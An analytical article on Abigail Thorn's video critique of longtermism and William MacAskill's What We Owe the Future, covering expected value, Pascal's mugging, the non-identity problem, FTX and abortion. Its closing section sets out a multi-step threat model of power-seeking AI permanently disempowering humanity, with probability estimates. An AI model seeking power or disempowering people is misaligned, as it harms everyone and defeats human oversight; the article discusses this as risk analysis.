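# Abigail Thorn's critique of longtermism and William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future

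## The video, the book and the idea of longtermism

On 24 February 2023 Abigail Thorn published *The Rich Have Their Own Ethics*, a video essay about effective altruism, the movement and outlook that use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. A little over a third of the video is about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. The main text she discusses in that part is *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argued for longtermism to a general audience. MacAskill also co-founded the effective altruism movement, and Thorn treats the book and the movement together.

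Thorn is an English actress and playwright with a philosophy degree from the University of St Andrews. She started her YouTube channel, Philosophy Tube, in 2013, after university tuition fees in England tripled. She described its purpose as giving away a philosophy degree for free. In the early videos she talked to the camera. Since 2018 she has made theatrical pieces with sets, costumes and characters, usually on a social or political question and from a left-wing point of view. The channel had about 1.3 million subscribers when the effective altruism video came out.

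Thorn's video runs about 42 minutes and has a published bibliography. After an introduction, she explains effective altruism (from 2:23), then discusses Sam Bankman-Fried (from 7:27), the movement's best-known donor and the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed three months earlier. The part on longtermism starts at 15:23 and lasts fifteen minutes. The last part, "How Do We Change the World?" (from 30:34), covers charity and systemic change, meaning change to the laws, institutions or economic arrangements that produce a harm.

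Thorn discusses two longtermist books, MacAskill's and *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, who is also an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of the movement. Ord surveys existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He estimates the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

In a comment under the video, Thorn wrote that she had tried her "very best to keep things even-handed and educational". Near the end of the video, she tells viewers that she "would never tell you to either join or not join" the movement, and that her job is to explain the theory and why people believe it. She closes by asking whether we should work within existing structures or overthrow them, and leaves the answer to the audience.

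### How effective altruists received it

Members of the movement discussed the video on the Effective Altruism Forum, their main online meeting place, and some had expected worse. In a thread that predates the release, *possible upcoming lefttube video about ea*, one member predicted from Thorn's reading list that she would try to be balanced but would inherit the flaws of her secondary sources, most of which were hostile and, in this member's view, often misleading. A viewer who saw the video early on the streaming service Nebula later wrote in the thread that it was "reasonably evenhanded" and that Thorn had read both MacAskill and Ord as well as their critics, but found some of her objections "hand-wavey" or "shallow". One objection the viewer found shallow was her answer to fears of a malicious artificial intelligence, which the viewer paraphrased as saying that complex programs need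 special hardware and people can switch it off.

*Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube’s “The Rich Have Their Own Ethics”*, a longer post by a member who disagrees with Thorn on several points, describes the video as generally well researched and as good-faith criticism. The poster was pleasantly surprised by her account of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. One of the poster's complaints is that Thorn conflates longtermism with the effort to reduce existential risk. Many people who work on existential risk have no special commitment to the far future and are motivated by protecting people now alive and their grandchildren. The poster guesses that such people are the majority but knows of no poll that would settle it.

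Other members were less enthusiastic. One called the video "a mixed bag", objecting that most effective altruists are not rich, that longtermism and FTX took up too much of the video, and that Thorn's professed neutrality conflicted with her portrayal of the movement as a set of conservative capitalists and techno-utopians. The same person liked her treatment of the movement's lack of internal democracy. Another thought the video began well but weakened after 35 minutes and avoided the key points of disagreement. Several people, including some who admired the video, regretted the lack of any real discussion of animal welfare, one of the movement's main causes.

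These reactions come from a handful of people who chose to comment, most of them sympathetic to the movement Thorn was criticising. Their praise is more telling in one way, because they had no motive to flatter her, but much of it was relative. One of the warmest comments called the video even-handed "for a leftist critic" and advised readers to adjust their expectations for a forty-minute YouTube production aimed at newcomers. A fair tone also doesn't make the arguments sound, and judging them requires a more exact idea of what Thorn was criticising.

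### Effective altruism, longtermism and strong longtermism

Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" in December 2011, while they were founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. For some years nobody fixed its meaning. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) proposed defining it as the use of evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and the use of the findings to try to improve the world. He tentatively understands "the good" as wellbeing, and counts everyone's equally. He also insists that the definition contains no moral claim. It describes a project that someone can take up without believing that anybody has a duty to do so, or that those who do must give up any particular share of their income.

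The movement's best-known work concerns global health. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, the charity evaluator GiveWell found that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, whereas governments in rich countries will typically spend more than $1 million to save a life. A donor who cares equally about everyone has an obvious reason to buy bednets. Many in the movement extend the same impartiality to animals and to people who do not yet exist.

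Unlike effective altruism, longtermism is a moral claim, so it can be false. Someone can look for the most effective ways to help others, conclude that no one can influence the far future, and still be an effective altruist. An objection to longtermism therefore may not apply to the wider movement.

The claim also has a weaker and a stronger form, which MacAskill distinguished in an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded. Longtermism, as he uses the word, makes the long-term future one key priority among several. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices today. He gave two reasons for defending only the weaker claim in public. First, he guessed that society spends roughly 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations and said he would be "a very happy man"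 if the figure reached 1%, so he thought it hardly mattered for now how far beyond that society ought to go. Second, he felt very confident of the weaker claim, while the stronger one was "much more controversial".

Not everyone uses the term this way. In *Problems for Impartiality*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell defines longtermism as the idea that anyone trying to do as much good as possible should prioritise actions that affect the very long-term future, which is closer to the strong version. Refuting that version still leaves the modest view in MacAskill's book to be addressed, though defenders who fall back on the modest view give up much of what made longtermism striking.

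### The three premises

MacAskill's case rests on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives better. These premises may "seem boringly obvious", as Baggini writes in *Save the Children’s Children*, a review of the book, but their implications are not.

MacAskill supports the premise that future people count with the case of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will later cut herself on the shards, the hiker has the same reason to clear them up whether the injury would happen in a week or in a century. *The Case for Longtermism* (Greaves, 2019) puts the underlying thought more generally, holding that so far as consequences matter at all, they all matter equally, however remote they are in space or time. MacAskill's argument in the book needs only the weaker claim that future people matter significantly. He allows that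 we may favour our families and fellow citizens, and that we owe something to contemporaries who have benefited us, as future people have not. He compares future people to the inhabitants of an undiscovered Atlantis, with whom we have no ties but whose water we should still hesitate to poison.

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity does the same, with about eight billion people living in each century, some eighty trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for every person now alive. If humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which MacAskill conservatively puts at five hundred million years from now, the ratio is about five million to one. Nobody knows whether either condition will hold, so how much weight to give these figures is a question about expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

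The remaining premise, that we can make future lives go better, covers two kinds of action. We can try to improve the values and institutions that later generations inherit, or try to make sure there are later generations at all, for instance by screening wastewater to catch new pathogens before they cause a pandemic. MacAskill judges any such change by multiplying three factors: its significance (how much better it makes the world while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway).

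### From the premises to a priority

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. Plant (2023) shows this with a parody in an academic review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. The parody's premises are that philosophers matter, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. Nobody would infer from these that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. Plant is not hostile to the project. He wrote that he had wanted to share MacAskill's enthusiasm, and a foundation that MacAskill directed helped to fund his research.

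Part of the repair is easy. If numbers matter morally, eighty trillion future people have a claim that a small profession like philosophy lacks. But a priority is relative to the alternatives, so MacAskill also needs the premise that effort spent on the far future does at least roughly as much good as the same effort spent elsewhere, on bednets for example. Plant complains that the book neither defines "key priority" nor makes this comparison. The guess of 0.1% that MacAskill gave in his interview supports the premise a little, because the first efforts on a neglected problem often achieve the most, but only if the effects last.

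It is also uncertain whether they last. MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant suspects that it would have happened anyway, because the campaigns for the rights of women, gay people and animals each drew on ideas that many people reached at about the same time. Even on the generous assumption that the abolitionists brought abolition forward by 300 years, their achievement would be magnificent but would cover only 0.03% of the million years in the book's subtitle. Plant concedes that he is no historian, and his comparison is weaker than it looks. The campaign for women's rights in particular borrowed people and methods from abolitionism, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without it. Still, the burden of proof is on MacAskill, and a single disputed example is not enough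 to meet it.

Extinction avoids this difficulty because it is permanent, but it raises another. MacAskill acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that preventing extinction doesn't benefit future people, but only enables them to exist. Strictly speaking, then, the premise about making future people's lives go better does not cover the best-known longtermist cause. MacAskill has to add that the world loses something when people who would have had good lives never exist. He defends that claim in the book's eighth chapter, and many philosophers reject it.

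The phrase "of our time" reflects MacAskill's argument that the present is unusually open to influence. Part of his evidence is economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for ten thousand years, it would be 10<sup>86</sup> times its present size, yet there are fewer than 10<sup>67</sup> atoms within ten thousand light years of Earth. Growth near the current rate must therefore be a brief episode in a long history. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it shows only that our period is unusual in its rate of change. It takes a further step to conclude that people alive now have unusual power over what comes later. Plant is suspicious of that step, and points out that MacAskill himself has argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at the hinge of history.

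How much these gaps matter depends on how much MacAskill is claiming. He writes in the book that taking the premises seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". In the interview he says he would be content, for now, with 1% of society's resources. This smaller demand needs much less support. One could accept it without being a longtermist, because the dangers he lists, such as pandemics and great-power war, also threaten people alive today.

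## Future people, expected value and Pascal's mugging

MacAskill's book contains astronomical numbers, although asking for 1% of society's resources doesn't require them. Thorn's version of Pascal's mugging is about what happens when someone multiplies a number that large by a very small probability.

### The size of the future

MacAskill illustrates the future with a few pages of small icons, each standing for a great many people. According to *The Weight of Forever*, a review of the book by the philosopher Peter Wolfendale, MacAskill says it would take 20,000 such pages to show everyone who may live on Earth in the next 500 million years. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours calculates that eight billion people a century would total forty quadrillion (4 × 10<sup>16</sup>) over that period, in a passage that the magazine Merion West quotes.

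MacAskill defends the figure of 500 million years in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*. The Sun is slowly brightening, which will eventually make the Earth too hot for humans or leave too little carbon dioxide in the air for most trees and many crops. Some researchers think humans could survive on Earth for 1.3 billion years. MacAskill chose a shorter period because nobody knows which of these limits will come first, or when.

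Other assumptions give very different totals. In his summary of *What We Owe the Future* for the Next Big Idea Club, MacAskill says that humanity has 700,000 years to go if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which he wrote with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, puts the remaining time at just over 200,000 years on the same assumption, or sixteen trillion people at eight billion a century. In a note to *What We Owe the Future*, he imagines ten billion people around each of a hundred billion stars for a hundred trillion years, which gives 10<sup>35</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>33</sup> lives of a century each. He calls a future on this scale "not out of the question" but does not predict it. The high figure is nearly 10<sup>20</sup> times the low one, so the expected number of future people depends heavily on how probable each kind of future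 is.

### Expected value

A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives, so by this standard it beats saving four people for certain. People often make prudent everyday decisions in a similar way. Wolfendale gives the example of a patient who accepts an amputation rather than risk an infection spreading.

Now let *p* be the chance of extinction and *V* the value of the future if humanity survives. If extinction counts as zero, the expected value of the future is (1 − *p*) × *V*. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by a small amount, Δ*p*, therefore adds

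gain = Δ*p* × *V*.

Suppose for simplicity that *V* is the number of future lives, and that it equals forty quadrillion. Lowering the risk by one in a million is then worth forty billion lives, and lowering it by one in a trillion is worth forty thousand.

Strictly, *V* is an average over all the futures that might follow, long and short, good and bad, each weighted by its probability. Longtermists disagree about how large it is. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1% of the best future we could feasibly achieve. He reports that Ord thinks we have about an even chance of getting close to the best if we avoid major catastrophe over the next few centuries. On these figures, their estimates of *V* differ by a factor of about fifty, even if they agree on how many people there will be. MacAskill concludes that improving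 the future has over a hundred times more potential upside than prolonging it, though he finds it less clear how to make progress on improving it.

### "Super Hitler"

In the usual form of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to give you a quintillion days of happy life in return. You are almost sure this is a lie. But if you allow even one chance in ten quadrillion that it is true, the expected return is a hundred happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If you still refuse, the stranger can promise more. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

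*Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube’s “The Rich Have Their Own Ethics”* describes Thorn's version, in which the prize is that someone called "Super Hitler" is never born. His birth would mean that "the future is doomed". The chance of preventing it is one in a trillion, and more than a trillion future lives are at stake.

With exactly a trillion lives at stake, the gamble's expected value is 10<sup>−12</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1 life. The rule therefore ranks it equal to saving one person for certain and below saving two, which is odd but hardly monstrous. If the future is a thousand times larger, the expected value rises to a thousand lives, and anyone who follows the rule must let 999 people die for a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing. With forty quadrillion future people, the expected value is forty thousand lives, even though Super Hitler is no more likely than before.

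One defence is to lower the probability as the promised payoff rises. This works well enough against a mugger, who can invent a bigger promise more easily than he can keep it, but less well against longtermism, because the number of possible future people is estimated from astronomy rather than supplied by someone with a motive to exaggerate.

A forum member who summarised the video reported that MacAskill puts the problem to one side, whereas Thorn pursues it. MacAskill does set it aside in the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, where he writes that he thinks expected value theory is correct, "at least if we put to the side" the problem of tiny probabilities of enormous value. He also favours actions that look good on many different worldviews, such as developing clean technology, building bunkers and reducing the risk of war between great powers, even when something else ranks higher on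 a naive calculation. But he presents this as the best way for people with limited minds to follow expected value in practice, so it doesn't resolve cases where the calculation is correct and the answer still seems mad.

Philosophers call a willingness to accept such answers "fanaticism", and it is harder to avoid than it looks. Most people would trade a certain benefit for a 99% chance of a vastly greater one. But if someone keeps making trades of this kind, the chance of getting anything falls to one in a trillion after about 2,750 trades, although each one seemed to be an improvement. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has at least one of three unpalatable implications: that the whole series of trades is worth making, that it is sometimes right to pass up gains of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk, or that A can be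 better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Some philosophers accept the fanatical option. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that funding research with a tiny chance of allowing blissful minds to exist for ever can be better than saving one life for certain. So Thorn's example does not refute expected value theory by itself. It vividly illustrates a drawback that the theory's defenders already know about, but that MacAskill's general readers would have to find in the endnotes.

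### Three different probabilities

The poster replies to Thorn that existential risk is far higher than one in a trillion. Ord estimates it at one in six, with engineered pandemics alone contributing one in thirty. MacAskill's figures are lower. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future* he puts the risk of the end of civilisation this century at between 0.1% and 1%, and adds about 3% for a takeover by artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with ours. These are personal judgements, and MacAskill expected to disagree with several of them by the time the book appeared. Even so, 0.1% is a billion times the chance in Thorn's example.

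A commenter on *Some Reflections*, who admitted they hadn't watched the video, thought this reply missed the point. Critics who compare longtermism to a mugging are worried about a different small probability, the chance that the future is enormous. If most of the expected value comes from the slim possibility that our descendants fill the galaxy with digital minds, a high risk of extinction strengthens their objection, because it makes such a future even less likely.

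The poster largely agreed, but doubted that this was Thorn's argument, since she doesn't discuss whether a big future is plausible and her example needs only a trillion lives. The poster calculated that a population of ten billion would reach that total in 800 years, but the correct figure is 8,000, because a trillion lives is a hundred successive populations of ten billion, each living for eighty years. The error barely weakens the poster's case, since 8,000 years is not much longer than the time since the first cities, and only about 1% of the time humanity would have left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species.

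The two sides are partly discussing different probabilities. There are three: that a catastrophe happens, that a vast future follows if it doesn't, and that a particular action makes the difference. Ord's one in six is an estimate of only the first. If a trillion dollars, well spent, would halve that risk to one in twelve, an average contribution of $10,000 would lower it by a little less than one in a billion. So the risk can be large even if the chance that any one donor prevents the catastrophe is tiny.

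A single voter, however, is also very unlikely to decide a national election, but few people think voting is like paying a mugger, because many votes together do decide it. The same can be true of contributions to pandemic prevention. This is a good defence of acting on a small chance when the action belongs to a larger effort with a realistic chance of success, but it doesn't apply when the whole effort has only a remote chance of working.

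It also assumes that the effort pushes in the right direction. Another commenter pointed out that eating sushi on one day rather than another might have massive repercussions too, and that programmes to spread democracy or education might increase polarisation and instability. The commenter made an exception for nuclear disarmament and seed vaults. Wolfendale reports a similar objection from the philosopher Regina Rini, who likens planning for people millions of years from now to Stone Age chieftains putting aside sharpened flint for the spearheads of the twenty-first century. This doubt is serious for attempts to shape distant institutions, but weaker for screening wastewater for new pathogens, where it is clear how the work helps and the benefits start at once.

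The philosopher Christian Tarsney examined how much the difficulty of prediction weakens the case for longtermism, using models in which it gets harder to make a predictable difference the further ahead one looks. He found that the case is robust if one is willing to base decisions on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Otherwise, he concludes, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious. Thorn's example therefore points to a real weakness, though a longtermist can respond by defending those claims one at a time.

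### If the risk stays high

David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, has argued that a long habitable period for the Earth does not show that the expected number of future people is very large. Humanity will see those distant centuries only if it survives all the ones in between. Suppose that Ord's one in six applied to every century and not just the next. The chance of surviving *n* centuries would be (5/6)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the expected number of centuries survived would be

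5/6 + (5/6)<sup>2</sup> + (5/6)<sup>3</sup> + … = 5.

At eight billion people a century, that makes forty billion future people, a million times fewer than forty quadrillion.

If we eliminated this century's risk while later centuries kept theirs, the expected total would rise from five centuries to six. The gain would be one century at any other constant level of risk too, because eliminating a higher risk improves our chance of surviving this century by more, but the future we can then expect is shorter. Eight billion lives is still an enormous benefit, but it is no longer so large that it outweighs every other consideration however small our chance of securing it.

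The result depends on the risk staying high. If humanity survives this century and the risk then drops to one in ten thousand per century, we can expect ten thousand more centuries, with eighty trillion people. Ord evidently expects the risk to fall, because he gives humanity an even chance of a future close to the best possible, and he couldn't do that if he thought a one-in-six risk would recur every century forever.

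A longtermist also doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone might give a fall a probability of 1% and otherwise expect the risk to stay at one in six. If we survive this century, the low-risk possibility contributes 800 billion expected people, and the high-risk one about 48 billion. The low-risk possibility therefore accounts for about 94% of the expected future population, even though this person thinks it is almost certainly false.

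The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes the reasoning much further, in a passage that Thorstad quotes in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*. The blogger argues that if an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> happy future people has a 0.01% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> is still worth 10<sup>28</sup> lives. Thorstad objects that such critics assign a nontrivial probability to huge values without offering substantial new arguments for the claims he has challenged. In *How to neglect the long term*, however, Wilkinson finds a reply to Thorstad by the philosopher Richard Chappell convincing.

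Thorstad is right that a probability of 1% needs a defence, but so does a probability of one in a million. We would need remarkable knowledge of the coming millennia to be that sure the danger will never subside. His argument explains where the large numbers come from better than it rules them out. The blogger's version is a Pascal's mugging by any standard, because it relies on a chance of one in 10<sup>24</sup> that the tiny reduction in risk makes the difference and the vast future is real. That is a trillion times smaller than the chance in Thorn's example.

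### Who the future people will be

All these sums treat future people as a quantity, but who those people will be depends partly on what we do now. Each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child at a slightly different time, someone else would have been born. Any large policy changes when people meet and have children, so after a few generations the population will be entirely different from the one that would otherwise have existed.

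This creates the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government lets the climate deteriorate, and people two centuries later have hard lives that are still worth living. They can't complain that a better policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they would never have existed. The government seems to have done something wrong, but it is difficult to say whom it has wronged. MacAskill's example of broken glass on a trail avoids this difficulty, since we naturally imagine that the same child will walk there whether or not the hiker clears up the glass. Wolfendale objects that MacAskill is inconsistent, treating future people as fixed when he argues that they have claims on us and as changeable when he argues about creating them.

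One viewer objected under Thorn's video that the problem cancels itself out, because not taking a bus affects who will be born just as much as taking it. That is a sensible reason not to agonise over bus journeys. Likewise, if an action is as likely to cause Super Hitler's birth as to prevent it, its expected value is zero, so the mugging works only when one outcome is more likely than the other. But the objection doesn't apply to the climate case, where one policy predictably leaves people with worse lives than another.

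MacAskill's solution is to compare whole outcomes rather than ask who has been harmed. He uses this to attack what he calls the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. In one of his examples, a woman with a vitamin deficiency can have no child, conceive now and have a child who will suffer from migraines, or take supplements first and later have a child who won't. He argues that if neutrality is correct, having either child is exactly as good as having none, so the two children must be equally good options. But having the child without migraines is clearly better.

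The philosopher Kieran Setiya, whose objection Wolfendale endorses, denies that "neither better nor worse" implies "exactly as good". Becoming a philosopher may be neither better nor worse than becoming a poet, but it doesn't follow that an unemployed philosopher is as well off as an employed one. Similarly, the woman may be free to have a child or not, but have good reason to take the supplements if she does. Wolfendale adds that we can have duties to whoever comes after us without knowing or determining who they will be.

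If Setiya is right, we still have reason to leave a decent climate to our successors, and extinction would still be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed. But we could no longer count the forty quadrillion people who would never be born as lost lives in *V*, which would remove the largest numbers from the argument.

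## What Thorn says about the book and its promotion

*What We Owe the Future* came out on 16 August 2022, with far more publicity than a philosophy book usually gets. The New Yorker, the New York Times, the BBC and The Atlantic featured the book or MacAskill, and Sam Harris, Ezra Klein and Tim Ferriss interviewed him. The blogger Scott Alexander, who lists these appearances in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, joked that if books exist to justify publicity campaigns, MacAskill was "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". He attributed the publicity to a rich and well-organised movement that had decided to make longtermism famous. Its leaders had asked people to preorder the book as early as March, and Alexander had forgotten doing so until his copy arrived.

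### Elon Musk's recommendation

Shortly before publication, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that the book was "worth reading" and "a close match for my philosophy" (Benzinga, *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy*). Thorn mentions the recommendation less than three minutes into her video. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum accused her of manufacturing controversy, saying that Musk has little or no importance to the movement.

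The objection is fair as a description of Musk's beliefs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is Elon Musk on Board With Effective Altruism* asked how close the match was and called his record "choppy". Musk's best-known plan for humanity's survival is to settle Mars. In an interview with the political theorist Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill said he knew of no effective altruist who considered that a priority. He pointed out that a refuge on the seabed, underground or in Antarctica would be cheaper and far more hospitable.

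But MacAskill didn't treat Musk as marginal. Earlier in 2022 he had texted Musk to suggest that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried might buy Twitter together, and the messages later became public in a lawsuit. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill explained that Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth, which in 2022 would have meant over $100 billion. Estimates of Bankman-Fried's whole fortune never went much above a fifth of that. Musk contributed little to the movement's ideas, but he could have become by far its largest donor.

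Elon Musk's endorsement of the book can't show that longtermism is false. It has no bearing on how much future people matter, and he could equally have endorsed bednets. At most, it bears on whether longtermism requires anything uncomfortable of the very rich. When a billionaire finds his own philosophy in a book about what we owe to others, it is reasonable to wonder how much accepting its argument would require of him. But one tweet is weak evidence, and MacAskill does make demands. He told Mounk that people who earn to give should consider donating half their income or more.

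### FTX and the Future Fund

MacAskill's connection with Bankman-Fried was much closer. They met in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and MacAskill encouraged him to earn to give. In 2022 MacAskill became an adviser to the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic fund for longtermist work. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022) that the fund had awarded $160 million by September 2022. This included $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, and $15 million for Longview, a philanthropic organisation that listed him as an adviser.

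In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary counts roughly another $7 million in fellowships, prizes and similar awards at these and other organisations MacAskill was affiliated with. These sums total about $36 million, more than a fifth of the $160 million. The conflict of interest is plain, even though Longview was to use its share to make its own grants, so not all the money stayed with MacAskill's colleagues.

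FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022, three months after the book came out. The people running the Future Fund resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. MacAskill, who resigned with them, wrote of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception".

According to one viewer, Thorn doesn't blame the collapse directly on effective altruist philosophy. She suggests that the movement's desire for influence may have made it easy for someone like Bankman-Fried to exploit. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and another of the movement's main donors, was harsher, writing that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient rationalisation for it.

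MacAskill replied to this kind of charge in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), writing that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He cited passages from his own book and from Ord's *The Precipice*. But Kahn noticed that these passages oppose such reasoning partly because the bad publicity would do the cause more harm than good. That argument is weak against someone who is sure he won't be caught.

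The economist Tyler Cowen once asked Bankman-Fried whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried said yes. Cowen put the same bet to MacAskill in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler recorded four months before the collapse. Unlike Bankman-Fried, MacAskill was inclined to refuse, but he admitted that refusing would be hard to justify. He thought the bet became more defensible at better odds, so Cowen offered him 90%, to be played 200 times. At those odds, the chance that anything would survive all 200 rounds is less than one in a billion.

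Bankman-Fried was openly willing to take a reckless gamble if its expected value was high enough, but that doesn't mean philosophy caused the fraud. People commit fraud without being motivated by moral theory, and he may have used the theory to excuse what he wanted to do anyway.

Critics also dispute how Thorn handles earning to give. Jessica Wen, who runs a group for engineers interested in effective altruism, objected to what she took to be an insinuation that the strategy leads to disasters like FTX. In *On Philosophy Tube's video on effective altruism*, she pointed out that 80,000 Hours explicitly tells people not to take harmful jobs, even if they expect the good to outweigh the harm. Another viewer thought the movement had mostly stopped promoting earning to give, but a third knew many people who had joined after 2015 and still heard mainly about it.

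MacAskill still defends it for a minority of people. He told Mounk that having introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism was "a matter of great shame". The lesson he drew about power was that nobody should assume a good person will keep behaving well when success brings temptation and there is no oversight. This is close to Thorn's suggestion about influence, and it applies to the movement's leaders as much as to its donors.

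Crary considers the criticism of longtermism's ties to FTX correct but "desperately incomplete". She thinks an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is part of the philosophy, so the movement would have had this fault even if its largest donors had all been honest.

### Reproductive rights

Thorn also complains that the book contains "almost zero discussion of reproductive rights", and says this is how you can tell that a man wrote it. She says that if she were publishing a book about our duties to unborn people, she would begin it with a warning in 72-point type not to use it to criminalise abortion. She adds that MacAskill may discuss the subject in a future edition.

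MacAskill writes in the book that "whether to have children is a deeply personal choice", that we shouldn't scold people who choose not to, and that governments should not ban abortion or limit access to contraception. *Some Reflections* quotes this passage and calls Thorn's criticism "needlessly antagonistic", because MacAskill says almost exactly what she wanted him to say. The passage is only two sentences long, so "almost zero" is accurate, but a viewer who hadn't read the book would probably conclude that he had never stated a position.

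One commenter on the post made a better objection, that the passage appears abruptly and the book's reasoning doesn't support it. Another thought the reasoning pointed the other way. This commenter argued that progressives who treat abortion as an entirely personal choice give essentially no weight to the life the child would have had, while a longtermist has to give it some, so a longtermist's support for abortion will always depend on the facts of the case, which is not what left-wing readers want to hear.

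The second commenter is partly right. Since MacAskill rejects the intuition of neutrality, he has to say that, other things being equal, an abortion that leaves the world with one fewer happy person makes the world worse. But the same is true of contraception, celibacy and stopping at two children. The argument gives a fetus no special status, whereas the usual case against abortion is that it kills someone who already exists. Many women who end a pregnancy also later have a child they would not otherwise have had, and in those cases the number of people may not change.

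Cowen asked MacAskill whether effective altruists should oppose abortion. MacAskill didn't think so. He reasoned that a very successful programme to raise birth rates might add a billion people, while extinction would prevent trillions upon trillions of lives. He therefore thought today's population matters most for how it affects humanity's long-term prospects. He added that even if larger families are good, restricting women's rights is very unlikely to be the best way to encourage them.

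Cowen replied that it didn't have to be the best way. It might be the thirty-seventh best and still do more good than harm. MacAskill seemed willing to subsidise births, and Cowen argued that penalising people for not having children is the same policy in reverse. MacAskill then said that although donating to charity is good, it doesn't follow that we should lock up people who don't. He said something similar probably holds for early abortion.

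Only this second answer works, because it separates what is good from what the state may force people to do. The comparison with charity even understates his case. Governments do compel people to help others through taxes, but a tax takes only money, while a ban on abortion makes a woman carry a pregnancy against her will. But the answer relies on a view about rights that isn't part of the argument for longtermism. So the first commenter was right that the book's reasoning doesn't support the passage. That reasoning doesn't contradict the passage either, because a theory of which outcomes are better can leave open what governments may do to bring them about.

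Whether the book needed a more prominent warning depends on who was likely to read it. The poster cited polls in which about 86% of people in Britain supported a right to abortion, and had seen no evidence that anyone but Thorn read the book as a threat to that right. But Cowen, who admired the book, had raised the question before it was published. The book also went on sale in the United States less than eight weeks after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion there. MacAskill had presumably finished writing by then, so the omission is easy to forgive. Still, American readers had more reason than British ones to want the warning at the start, especially as MacAskill lists having children among the personal decisions with the greatest impact.

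### *The Precipice* and artificial intelligence

Thorn prefers Ord's *The Precipice* to MacAskill's book. Wen agrees that Ord's book is more detailed, considers more points of view and is more persuasive, but finds it drier. Thorn also thinks MacAskill covers the risk from artificial intelligence in too little depth, and *Some Reflections* agrees.

*My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review by the forecaster Eli Lifland, makes both of these criticisms at length. Lifland shares MacAskill's concern for future people but would rather give a talented student *The Precipice* than MacAskill's book, because he finds it more accurate and clearer about priorities. His main complaint is that MacAskill's estimate of a 3% chance of an AI takeover this century is too low and appears only in an endnote. Lifland puts the chance at 35%.

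He reaches it by adapting a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who breaks the catastrophe into six steps. Lifland gives an 80% chance that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that can make plans and is capable enough to gain power. If so, he thinks it 85% likely that there will be strong incentives to use it, and 75% likely that making it safe will be much harder than making it look attractive. He then gives a 90% chance that some of these systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage, an 80% chance that they permanently disempower humanity, and a 95% chance that this destroys most of the future's value. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he multiplies them:

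0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35.

The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but small changes in the figures can change the answer considerably. If every figure were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 16%. Carlsmith's estimate began at 5% and later rose above 10%, and Lifland said that further thought might move his own anywhere from 10% to 90%.

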